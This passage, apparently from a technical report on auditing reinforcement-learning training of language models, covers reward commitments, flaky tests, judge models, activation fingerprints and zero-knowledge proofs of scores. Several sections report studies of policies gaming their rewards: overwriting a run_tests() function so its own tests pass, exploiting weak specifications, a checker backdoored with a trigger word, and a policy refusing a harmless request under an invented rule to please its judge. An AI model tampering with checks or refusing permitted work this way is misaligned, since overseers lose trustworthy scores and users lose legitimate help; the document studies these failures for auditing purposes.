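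The simplest remedy for dependence on outside services is to remove it. Du and colleagues pack everything the tests need into the image, so scores don't depend on the state of the network.

### One coding task, from rollout to recomputed score

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the sum of the primes below $n$, and the hidden tests call it with 2, 20 and 1,000,000. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward function that would do for this. It writes the candidate program and the tests into a temporary directory, runs the tests with a 3-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. (The textbook warns that real training needs a hardened sandbox, meaning an isolated environment with restricted access.)

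The policy writes four programs. The first is correct and fast, the second counts 1 as a prime, and the third leaves out 2. The fourth is correct but slow, taking 2.8 seconds to finish the tests. The rewards are (1, 0, 0, 1) and the advantages are (1, −1, −1, 1). For each rollout, the developer records the extracted program, the result and duration of every test, the number of attempts and the reward. The developer commits to these records before the auditor selects any steps.

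When the auditor selects this step, the developer opens the four rollouts, their records and the tests for the task. The auditor checks them against the published roots and starts a fresh container from the committed image. The auditor then runs all four programs, because each advantage depends on the whole group.

The first three scores match. The fourth program takes 3.1 seconds on the auditor's slightly slower machine, so its reward is 0. The advantages would then be (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), with the fourth changing sign even though nobody cheated. The auditor can at least see from the recorded 2.8 seconds that the program was close to the limit.

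The auditor should therefore check the rewards and the weights separately. They first compare the recomputed rewards with the recorded ones, allowing for some mismatches that occur even in honest training. They then replay the weight update with the *recorded* rewards, so that one slow program doesn't make the weights appear wrong.

### Why honest re-runs disagree

Timing can matter far more than in this example. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares two ways of running the same kind of test under a 0.1-second limit. One model with 32 billion weights had a pass rate of 18.71% in a local sandbox, which also gave unstable times for the same code, and 0.57% in the other setup.

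Other disagreements come from flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same code. In ordinary software they seem to be rare and concentrated in a few versions. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) reports flaky behaviour in 7 of 2,162 software versions (0.32%). Three versions of one project accounted for 17 failures in 64,860 test runs, or 0.03%, and one version of another project failed in 5 of its 30 runs.

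Reinforcement-learning systems can be much less reliable, because they run so many sandboxes at once. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of a sample of the coding model's early rollouts, about 16% of which contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. The developers traced most of the incorrect executions to bugs in their own framework and fixed them, so the 16% figure is for an immature system.

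An auditor who rebuilds the environment instead of loading the committed image may do even worse. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a home-made evaluator for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real software. Known-correct repairs failed every time on 23 of 50 tasks. In seven of these, the names of the tests had changed. The evaluator's developers then replaced or repaired the faulty tasks and identified every image by its digest.

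Even with the right image, a flaky test may behave differently on other hardware. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reports that only 62 of 137 known flaky tests (45.3%) gave differing results on new machines, and 61 never varied in 100 runs. Reading a flaky test may not reveal the cause. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026), the code and logs revealed the cause for only 42% of 86 flaky end-to-end tests.

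If a test downloads a web page that its owner has since edited, the result may change permanently. Rerunning the test will keep giving the new result, so the auditor needs a snapshot of the earlier page to recover the original score.

### Setting a tolerance

Suppose a correct program fails its tests by chance with probability $q$ on each run. The developer's run and the auditor's run then disagree with probability

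$$d = 2q(1-q)$$

which is about $2q$ when $q$ is small. If the auditor re-runs $n$ such programs independently, the number of disagreements $X$ follows a binomial distribution. The auditor picks the smallest tolerance $k$ for which

$$\Pr(X > k) \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of accusing an honest developer.

With $q$ = 0.03% and $n$ = 10,000, the auditor should expect 6 disagreements. Allowing up to 12 keeps the chance of a false accusation just under 1%. The auditor would then catch a developer who falsified 14 rewards per 10,000 about 96% of the time. A developer who falsified only 6 per 10,000 would pass more than half the time, and would have 600 false rewards in a run of a million rollouts.

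The auditor should follow up each disagreement, even when the total is within the tolerance. If the record shows a pass and the re-run fails, a few more runs will usually show whether the program can pass. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that 99% of flaky jobs in an automated build system succeeded within five reruns. A recorded failure that now passes is harder to explain, because the original fault may be rare or specific to one machine. A dishonest developer would therefore find it safer to record false failures than false passes.

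The checker can be designed to limit this. If the committed rule gives 0 only after three failed runs, a correct program that fails one run in six gets a false zero about 0.5% of the time, but a wrong program that sometimes passes by luck also gets three chances. The rule can also separate failed tests from infrastructure errors, which *SWEPatchTest* (2026) classes as unresolved rather than as a pass or a stable failure.

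The developer benefits from a generous estimate of $q$, so the auditor should measure it on the committed image, using reference solutions. If a suite passes 1,000 times in a row, its failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. However, *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), which describes 10,000 runs of each test per release, warns that the measured rate may be an average over changing conditions. Flaky failures also cluster by task, so the auditor should sample whole tasks and treat the rollouts within each as related.

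### Errors that every re-run repeats

A checker that wrongly rejects an answer will normally reject it again in the audit. These false negatives don't cause disagreement, so the tolerance shouldn't include them, even though they are far more common than flaky failures. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept an average of 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. In one review of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

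Software tests can be too strict in the same way. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for tests that require details missing from the task description. One task is to stop a date form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but its test also requires the exact output "0-0-0". Two language models flagged such tests in 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of public tasks in the harder SWE-bench Pro. After a model loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, 61% of 2,186 failed repairs passed. Some of these repairs may still be wrong, since forcing the model to loosen unflagged tests let 29% of failed repairs pass.

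Re-running a reward program also reproduces its false positives, which the policy can learn to trigger. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a first training run in which the share of programs passing formal verification rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. The model had partly learned to exploit weak specifications, which a program can satisfy without doing the intended job. An auditor who repeated those verifications would have confirmed the recorded rewards.

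A dishonest developer could put such a loophole in the checker on purpose. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, Gupta and Joshi used a checker that also rewarded wrong answers if they contained the trigger "python". Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A developer who committed to such a checker wouldn't need to falsify any rewards. Agreement between the two scores shows that the developer used the committed program, but someone still has to examine what that program rewards.

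### When the policy overwrites its tests

The policy can also tamper with the checker while it is running. In one openly released experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that a response could replace this function. A response could do so by defining another function with the same name, because the environment defined run_tests() before loading the model's code.

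The researchers used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt for 200 steps. Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run without a countermeasure. The researchers then tested the trained models with the function's name drawn from ten alternatives, so memorising "run_tests" wouldn't be enough. In 79% of responses, the code passed only the model's own version of the tests. Another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the function. Models trained without the loophole exploited it about 0% of the time.

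An auditor can detect this tampering by running the hidden tests in a separate process that the response can't alter, which gives a score of 0. If the auditor only repeats the committed procedure exactly, the response replaces run_tests() again and gets the same false score. The auditor should still do both, because the exact repeat tests whether the developer recorded the reward honestly.

Coding agents make this harder because they edit files over many turns. In LEGO-RL, the checker examines the sandbox as the agent leaves it. If an agent has rewritten a test file, an auditor who reconstructs the final sandbox from the logged actions will reproduce the false score, but one who copies the agent's other changes into a clean sandbox with the original tests will get the true score. The commitment should therefore state which files the checker takes from the agent's sandbox, and the transcript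 should contain a digest of the sandbox just before scoring.

Du and colleagues prevent some of this tampering. Each rollout gets a fresh sandbox, the grading tools are read-only, and the agent can't change the network restrictions. The fresh sandbox also means the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct what earlier rollouts left behind.

### Testing the checker before training

An auditor can look for loopholes in a reward program before the policy learns to exploit them. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests reward programs by taking a logged response from a search agent, making one change that breaks a rule, and comparing the scores of the two versions. The change counts as a successful attack if the altered response scores at least as well as the original.

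The paper's main example is a reward that combines answer quality, citations, search costs and several penalties. The paper tests three changes: deleting all the searches, citing a document that doesn't exist, and citing a real document that the agent never retrieved. The first two never succeeded on 593 questions. The third succeeded on 4.30% when the attack chose the replacement without seeing the correct answer, and on 6.66% when it chose whichever of up to eight candidates scored highest.

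Adding a penalty of 1.2 for citing an unretrieved document stopped every attack tested, but a larger set of penalties let 3.37% through. In one case, the altered citation raised the original reward by 0.81, which the new penalty turned into a loss of 0.39. The larger set, however, also deducted 0.8 from the original response for citing a document outside the benchmark's list of supporting evidence. The alteration removed that deduction, so the rule-breaking response scored 0.41 higher than the original. An auditor who read the list of penalties would probably have judged the larger set stricter.

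Finding no successful attack doesn't prove that none exists. For $n$ independent questions with no successes, Liu and colleagues give an upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 0.50% for 593 questions. This applies only to the attacks they tried, on a fixed collection of documents with no live web access.

A penalty in the committed code may also have little influence on training. In one reported run, only 18 of 58,368 rollouts incurred the new penalty. GRPO's normalisation cancels the penalty completely when every response in a group breaks the rule, which happened in two of the seven groups containing those rollouts.

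*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) checks for the opposite error, a program that forbids legitimate actions. The program converts a written policy into rules for an agent's tool calls, such as allowing a payment only to a recipient the user named. It is deterministic, so an auditor can rerun it on a stored rollout and get the same verdicts. Yu used the verdicts to choose training examples, and the share of rollouts that broke a rule fell from 37.2% to 10.3%.

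Yu recommends a preflight check in which the developer runs the untrained model's rollouts through the program and confirms that the program doesn't block any action the user asked for. On Yu's rules, the check found blocked requests in five tasks. Those tasks accounted for 26 of the 71 successful training rollouts that the program had marked as violations. Yu trained with the rules unchanged. One rule had blocked every successful payment in the training data, and the trained model largely stopped making payments on new tasks. Allowed payment calls fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 rollouts.

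Both tests need only the checker and some logged responses. An auditor could run them when the developer commits to the checker, before training starts.

### Benchmark gains as evidence of the reward

A trained model's better scores are weak evidence that the developer used the declared reward, because random rewards can also raise scores. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether an answer was correct. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

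*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributes it to contamination, the presence of the benchmark's problems in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation with the finding that random-reward training helped the model complete MATH-500 problems from partial prompts, but not problems from the newer LiveMathBench.

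Contamination doesn't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems and trained intermediate versions of OLMo-2 on them. Some later versions improved a great deal with random rewards. In the best of 32 runs, one went from 20.5% to 68.5%, even though random tokens had replaced every training question, leaving only the instruction to solve a maths problem. Average gains in a related experiment were much smaller, between 0.6 and 13.7 points. Mao and colleagues conclude that the training can bring out abilities the model already has.

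Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Shao and colleagues suggest that PPO-style clipping favours behaviour to which the model already assigns high probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping provides a useful signal, and argues that under random rewards clipping mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. An auditor needs to know only that benchmark scores can rise even when the rewards contain no information about correctness.

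A developer could respond with a control run showing that random rewards don't help their model. That would be some evidence that the real rewards tracked correct answers, but it wouldn't show that the developer applied the declared checker to every rollout. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, and to 75.85% with none flipped. A developer who falsified a large share of the rewards for some other purpose might therefore report most of the expected gain.

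## Committing to reward models and language-model judges

A program can check a sum or run a test suite, but it can't measure how good an essay is, so developers use neural networks to score responses to open-ended tasks. A reward model scores a response in a single pass, while a prompted judge writes a verdict, often after reasoning at length. An auditor can re-run either, but more settings affect the result than with a program, and runs on different chips rarely agree to the last digit, even when no one has cheated.

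### What determines a model's score

The developer needs to commit to at least these items:

- the scorer's finished weights
- the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and the rule for cutting text that is too long
- the prompt template, with its rubric and any reference answer
- the numerical precision, including any quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits), and the software that runs the model
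- the sampling settings and random seeds, if the scorer writes text
- the rule that turns the scorer's output into a reward, including any rescaling and the treatment of malformed outputs
- the schedule of any updates to the scorer during the run.

The rule for turning outputs into rewards can reverse an advantage by itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked judges for a whole-number score from 0 to 9. For a finer signal, they then used the expected score as the reward:

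$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

Suppose the judge gives response A an 8 with probability 0.55 and a 3 with probability 0.45, and gives response B a 7 with probability 1. If the developer uses the most likely score, A wins by 8 to 7. If the developer uses the expected score, $\sum_x x\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge gives to score $x$, B wins by 7 to 5.75. GRPO on this pair gives A and B advantages of (1, −1) under the first rule and (−1, 1) under the second.

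Before a final round of training, 5% to 10% of the outputs from Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges were malformed, for instance because the judge repeated itself or never stopped. The final round cut this to under 1%. With the earlier judges, a developer who could decide afterwards how to score a malformed verdict could have chosen the reward for up to one response in ten.

A judge that samples its reasoning can give the same response different scores under different random seeds. If a judge passes a poor response 20% of the time, a developer who tries up to ten seeds has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass. To prevent this, the developer can commit to a secret value before the run and compute each seed by hashing that value with the step and rollout numbers.

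Rescaling rewards often makes no difference, because GRPO's normalisation cancels any constant added to a group's rewards and any positive factor multiplying them. But it matters when the developer combines scorers. For example, if the reward is the lower of two models' scores, each model's scaling affects which score is lower.

### Judges that change during the run

Developers can have honest reasons to replace a judge partway through training. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult maths problems. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Training on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The experiments compared separate models rather than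 following one policy through training, but a judge may likewise become less accurate as the policy it scores improves.

The commitment should specify the steps at which the judge will change and how the developer will choose the judge's new training data, so that the developer can't pick the most convenient version later. The developer should record the digest of each new version in an amended specification, which applies only to later rollouts.

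The auditor then has to check each step with the version used at that step. In Singh and colleagues' tests, switching to a judge trained on stronger models' answers changed accuracy on the weaker models' answers by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. If an auditor re-scored early rollouts with the final judge, some honestly reported rewards would look false.

### Judges behind another company's service

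A developer can't compute the digest of weights that it doesn't have. As Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* points out, most judges depend on closed services that are opaque, may change without notice and can't be reproduced with confidence. (Gensyn is a company that builds systems for running machine learning on many parties' computers.)

The developer can still commit to the model's name, the exact request and the reply. But the company may alter or withdraw the model, so if the auditor sent the same request a year later and got a different score, that wouldn't show whether the developer had lied. If the company signed each reply, the developer couldn't invent one, but the signature wouldn't prove which weights produced it.

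Dated model names help somewhat. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5 as the evaluator for one benchmark because its clearer versioning gave more stable results. The auditor must still trust the company's claim that the weights behind a name stayed the same. Unless the company publishes its own commitment and helps with the audit, the developer needs a judge whose weights it holds, such as an open-weight model.

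### Re-running the scorer and comparing activations

If the auditor is allowed to hold the scorer's weights, the simplest check is to run the scorer again. As with weight updates, the results may differ slightly because chips add numbers in different orders. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Such differences build up as the model runs.

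The auditor therefore needs a tolerance, but a single score is weak evidence of which model produced it, since a cheaper model might output nearly the same number. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare activations instead, which are the intermediate values inside the network. They designed the method for customers who pay someone else to run a language model. For a judge, it would work as follows:

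1. While the judge writes its verdict, the developer takes the activations for each stretch of 32 tokens and keeps the 128 largest, together with their positions.
2. The developer encodes them as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. For Llama 3.1 8B, storing all the activations for 32 tokens would take 262 KB (32 tokens × 4,096 values × 2 bytes).
3. The developer commits to these fingerprints along with the verdict and the score.
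4. The auditor runs the committed judge on the recorded text, finds the largest activations, and checks whether they match the fingerprints within set thresholds.

In Ong and colleagues' tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or precision, and raised no false alarms across several types of chip. The fingerprints for a 1,000-token verdict take up about 8 KB, or 8 GB for a million verdicts.

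Checking a judge is also faster than the original run, because the judge writes its verdict one token at a time, while the auditor already has the text and can process it all at once. A reward model doesn't write anything, so re-running it saves no time. The developer would have to take the fingerprints from the reward model's activations on the text it scores.

Matching activations show that the committed judge processed the verdict, but not that it wrote it. A developer could write a favourable verdict by hand and run the real judge over it to get genuine fingerprints. To catch this, the auditor must check that the committed seed and sampling settings produce those tokens. MATS, a research programme in AI safety, describes a related method called Token-DiFR that detects sampling errors as well as altered models. It could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly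 within 300 output tokens.

Any tolerance on the score itself lets the developer alter it slightly, and GRPO can magnify the change as it does a tiny length penalty. Suppose four responses each have an honest score of 7.40 and the auditor accepts differences of up to 0.01. The developer reports 7.41 for the first and 7.39 for the others. The advantages are then (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), the same as for one correct answer among four. The developer could commit to rounding scores to one decimal place before normalising them, which would remove most of this freedom, but honest scores close to a rounding boundary would still sometimes round differently in the two runs.

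### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

An auditor without enough computing power can have two parties run the scorer and investigate only if they disagree. Computer scientists call this refereed delegation. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted it to neural networks. Applied to a judge's score, the procedure is:

1. Two providers run the committed judge on the same input and send the referee a digest of the result. If the digests match, the referee accepts the score.
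2. If they differ, the referee compares digests from earlier in the two runs to find the first step where the providers diverged. In a training run, a step is one weight update. For a judge, it would be the computation of one token.
3. Each provider lists every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, with digests of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
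4. The referee decides who is wrong about that entry. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the model's specification settles it. If they disagree about an input, a Merkle opening or the output of an earlier operation shows which value is right. If they disagree about an output, the referee recomputes that operation.

Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, so the referee can use a modest machine. The procedure identifies the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If both give the same false score, the referee accepts it because there is no dispute. The auditor therefore has to find a second provider that won't collude with the developer, and the developer has to trust that provider with the scorer's weights.

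Comparing digests also requires honest providers to agree on every bit. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that forces every chip to add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, Llama 8B took 98% longer to run than with standard software on an 80 GB A100 chip. A model with about a billion weights took 58% longer on a 40 GB A100 and 218% longer on the older T4. The 2025 version supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single chip, but developers usually run large judges at lower precision and across several chips.

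Gensyn's Judge, a system for evaluating AI outputs, combines Verde with a reproducible runtime. In its first demonstration, models bet on reasoning problems as the evidence came out, and Judge then determined which answer was right.

*Introducing REE* (Ortega, Decker and Boneville) describes the company's Reproducible Execution Environment, which packages the same approach for more than 40 open models. Each run produces an output and a receipt that ties it to the model, prompt and settings. Another party can validate the receipt by checking that it is consistent and unaltered, or verify it by running the job again. A developer who records a false score and builds a consistent receipt around it could pass validation, so an auditor of training rewards would have to re-run at least a sample of the jobs.

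### Proving a score without revealing the weights

A reward model may be a trade secret, and both methods above require another party to run it. A zero-knowledge proof instead lets the developer keep the full weights private. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for reward models that companies offer as a service.

Their system breaks the model's computation into thousands of small tasks. Matrix multiplications and additions become equations over whole numbers, and public lookup tables replace functions such as the exponential. To prove a matrix product $C = AB$, the system checks

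$$\widetilde{C}(u,v) = \sum_{k} \widetilde{A}(u,k)\,\widetilde{B}(k,v)$$

where $\widetilde{A}$ is a polynomial that equals the entries of $A$ when its inputs are zeros and ones, and likewise for $B$ and $C$. The sum runs over all strings $k$ of zeros and ones that index the columns of $A$. If $C$ contains an error, the two sides differ at almost every other point, so a check at a random point exposes the error without anyone repeating the multiplication. Other checks confirm that each task starts from the output of the one before it and that the weights match the developer's commitment. The last task outputs the reward.

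#### Tying the proof to one scoring call

A valid proof that a model computed a score could still be attached to the wrong response. VRMaaS therefore ties each reward to a request identifier, the digest of the weights, the numerical configuration, the program that checks the proof, and the order of the tasks. Another digest covers the whole package. The request identifier is a hash of the service, the customer, the prompt, the response, the service rules in force and a random value. For a training run, the developer could add the step and rollout numbers.

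To show why these fields matter, Liao and colleagues compared VRMaaS with a generic proof on two very small models. The generic proof correctly failed when they altered the proof or the reward, but it remained valid after each of the following six substitutions, all of which VRMaaS rejected.

| Substitution | What a dishonest developer could do |
|---|---|
| Another request identifier | Attach one response's score to another response |
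| An old request | Reuse an earlier proof for a new scoring call |
| Another model digest | Score with one reward model and name a different one |
| Another numerical configuration | Misstate the precision or the lookup tables |
| Another checking program | Have the proof interpreted under different rules |
| Another order of tasks | Present the proof as describing a different computation |

Designers could add the same fields to a generic proof system. With full-size reward models, VRMaaS gave the expected result in all 42 test cases (13 attacks and one valid package at each of three model sizes).

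#### What the proofs cost

Liao and colleagues tested the system on Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, using one A100 GPU. Proving that the computation used the committed weights took most of the time.

| Model size | Input length | Time to produce the proof | Part spent on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 256 tokens | 49.8 s | 37.9 s |
| 1 billion | 1,024 tokens | 94.3 s | 55.4 s |
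| 3 billion | 512 tokens | 122.9 s | 94.3 s |
| 8 billion | 512 tokens | 206.1 s | 154.6 s |

Checking a proof took between 1.94 and 5.11 seconds. The auditor doesn't receive the weights, but does see some values computed from them.

At 49.8 seconds each, proofs for a million scores would take

$$\frac{10^6 \times 49.8}{3600} \approx 13{,}800 \text{ hours}$$

on one such machine. A random sample of 1,000 would take about 14 hours, or about 57 hours at the rate for the largest model. If 0.5% of the committed scores were false, the sample would include at least one of them 99.3% of the time, and the developer would be unable to prove it. If only 0.1% were false, the chance would fall to 63%.

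These times are for short texts. A reasoning model's rollout can run to 10,000 tokens, about ten times the longest input in the tests.

#### Tokenisation and fixed-point arithmetic

The proof begins after tokenisation, with the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model. The request identifier contains a digest of the response, but nothing in the proof connects this digest to those numbers. A developer could therefore name one response and prove the score of another. The reward also depends on the activations at the last token, whose position comes from outside the proof.

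An auditor who has the response could close this gap by tokenising it and looking up each token's numbers in the model's lookup table. To allow this, the developer would have to open the relevant rows of that table and the starting values of the proof.

The proved model also differs slightly from the original because it uses fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a small fixed unit. Liao and colleagues scored 200 pairs of responses at each combination of model size and length. The two versions gave the same response the higher score in 93.5% to 99% of pairs, with less agreement on longer texts. In one pair, the original model scored the responses 29.00 and 30.50, while the fixed-point version scored them 37.82 and 35.62. For that pair, GRPO would compute advantages of (−1, 1) from the original scores and (1, −1) from the proved ones.

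The developer should therefore train the policy on the fixed-point scores, so that the proof covers the exact scores used in the update. Fixed-point scores aren't always less accurate than the originals. On a benchmark of human preferences at 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell from 87% to 83% with the fixed-point version of the 8-billion-weight model, but rose from 75.5% to 77.5% with that of the 3-billion-weight model.

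But fixed-point scores are slower to compute. In the runs that produced proofs, one score took between 1.28 and 11.10 seconds before any proving began. At those speeds, a million scores would take about 360 to 3,100 hours of chip time, even if the developer proved only a sample of them. An implementation that didn't prepare for a proof might be faster.

### Why the choice of scorer matters

Two scorers that look equally good on a test set can train very different policies. Liu and colleagues used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as their standard of quality and trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models, on its scores for about 164,000 responses. Some judges output a score directly, while others learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. They then trained policies on each judge's rewards for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

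Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. Most of these policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained with the reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b.

The judges' test results didn't predict the difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the non-reasoning judge with 14 billion weights scored 87.8 and the reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the larger judge's score to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge's, but policies trained with it still exploited it. Policies also exploited a judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than one that averaged 200, and both judges produced weaker policies, on average, than a judge that averaged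 982.

A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to earn high scores from the reasoning judges by refusing requests, citing an invented rule that forbade them, and then praising its own refusal. One of the requests it refused was only for 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick, but the trick still worked. Re-running the judge would only have confirmed these rewards, as with an exploitable checker.

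Wang, Du and colleagues compared two reward models with the same accuracy in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026). They built one on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.2, and trained both on preference pairs from the same pool. They gave the Qwen model fewer pairs, so that each model picked the better response in 79.8% of test pairs. Then they used each reward model to train both Qwen and Llama policies, with the same method and three runs per combination.

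Afterwards, they asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, for which an honest response would be that the policy can't confirm them. They also asked ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
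| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama model to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. If a developer reported only the accuracy of 79.8%, readers could not tell which of the two had been used. The policies and reward models had only one to two billion weights, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models.

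Wang and colleagues also measured how much of each policy's improvement was real. With two larger reward models as the standard, they defined a capture index

$$\text{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

where $\Delta z_p$ is the gain in the score used for training and $\Delta z_g$ is the gain in the larger models' average score, both in standard deviations. By the end of training, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66, so roughly half of the apparent gain had no support from the larger models.

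One remedy they tried would add to what a developer must commit to. They checked a random share of rollouts by replacing the usual reward with the larger models' score and subtracting a penalty if the usual reward had been much too high. They raised the penalty as checks became rarer, so that the penalty times the probability of a check stayed constant. Policies trained with checks on 20% of rollouts beat the starting model in 71.4% of comparisons, against 67.2% with checks on 2% and 66.6% with none. Since a check changes the rollout's reward, the transcript would have to fix the larger models, the size of the penalty and the random seed that selects the rollouts.

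### How the scorer was trained

The checks on a score don't show how the scorer was trained. Liao and colleagues say that their proof doesn't show that a reward model is well trained or unbiased. A developer could train a reward model to give extra points for a hidden phrase, commit to it before the run, and still produce a valid proof for every score.

Even when a developer has no bad intent, the way a reward model is trained affects how easily a policy can exploit it. When Wang and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 64 responses, the average capture index was 0.42 with reward models trained on 5,000 preference pairs and 0.17 with those trained on 80,000. The number of pairs the developer used, and which ones, can't be determined from the digest of the finished weights.

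For an ordinary reward model, the developer can extend the proof back one stage to cover the reward model's own training. The training data are a fixed set of labelled pairs, so an auditor can replay the training with the methods for supervised learning, and chained commitments can link the resulting model to the policy's training run. Replay can't show where the labels came from, so the auditor needs separate evidence for that.

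A reasoning judge may itself be the product of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues finished training theirs with GRPO, using the reward

$$r = \frac{81 - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score for a response and $s$ is the score from gpt-oss-120b. An invalid score earned −1. To audit such a judge, one would need a second transcript with its own rollouts, seeds and rewards. The auditor could recompute the scores $s$, because gpt-oss-120b's weights are public and Liu and colleagues ran it without random sampling. But only OpenAI could document how it trained gpt-oss-120b.

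## Committing to critics and other baselines

The training code subtracts a baseline from each reward before using it to update the policy. In PPO the baseline comes from the critic, which the developer trains alongside the policy and discards afterwards. The proof should still cover the critic, because the baseline can change the average update. A baseline leaves that average unchanged only if the developer fixes the baseline before the policy acts, and the usual way of computing PPO's advantages can shift the average even then.

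### Why a baseline is harmless on average

Let $b(s)$ be a baseline that depends on the text so far, $s$, but not on the next token, $a$. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

$$= b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

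*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version, in which the baseline at a given token may depend on anything earlier in the rollout, but not on that token or anything after it.

In a single batch, however, changing the baseline from $b$ to $b'$ changes the update by $(b - b')\sum_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of rollout $i$, and that sum is rarely zero. For the four rollouts with rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), a baseline of 0 gives advantages of (1, 0, 0, 0), so the update only reinforces the correct answer. A baseline of 0.9 gives (0.1, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9), so the update mostly suppresses the wrong ones. Both baselines are valid, but they lead to different weights, so an auditor can't replay the step without the baseline values that were used.

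### Baselines chosen after the fact

Suppose the policy gives one of two answers, with a reward of 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. A baseline of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. But if the developer chooses the baseline after seeing each answer, using 2 for the right one and −1 for the wrong one, the advantages become −1 and +1. The policy then learns to give the wrong answer, even though the rewards are correct and replaying the step gives the same result.

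The proof fails here because $b$ now depends on $a$, so it can't come outside the sum. A baseline $b(s,a)$ that depends on the action is legitimate only if the developer adds back what it removes:

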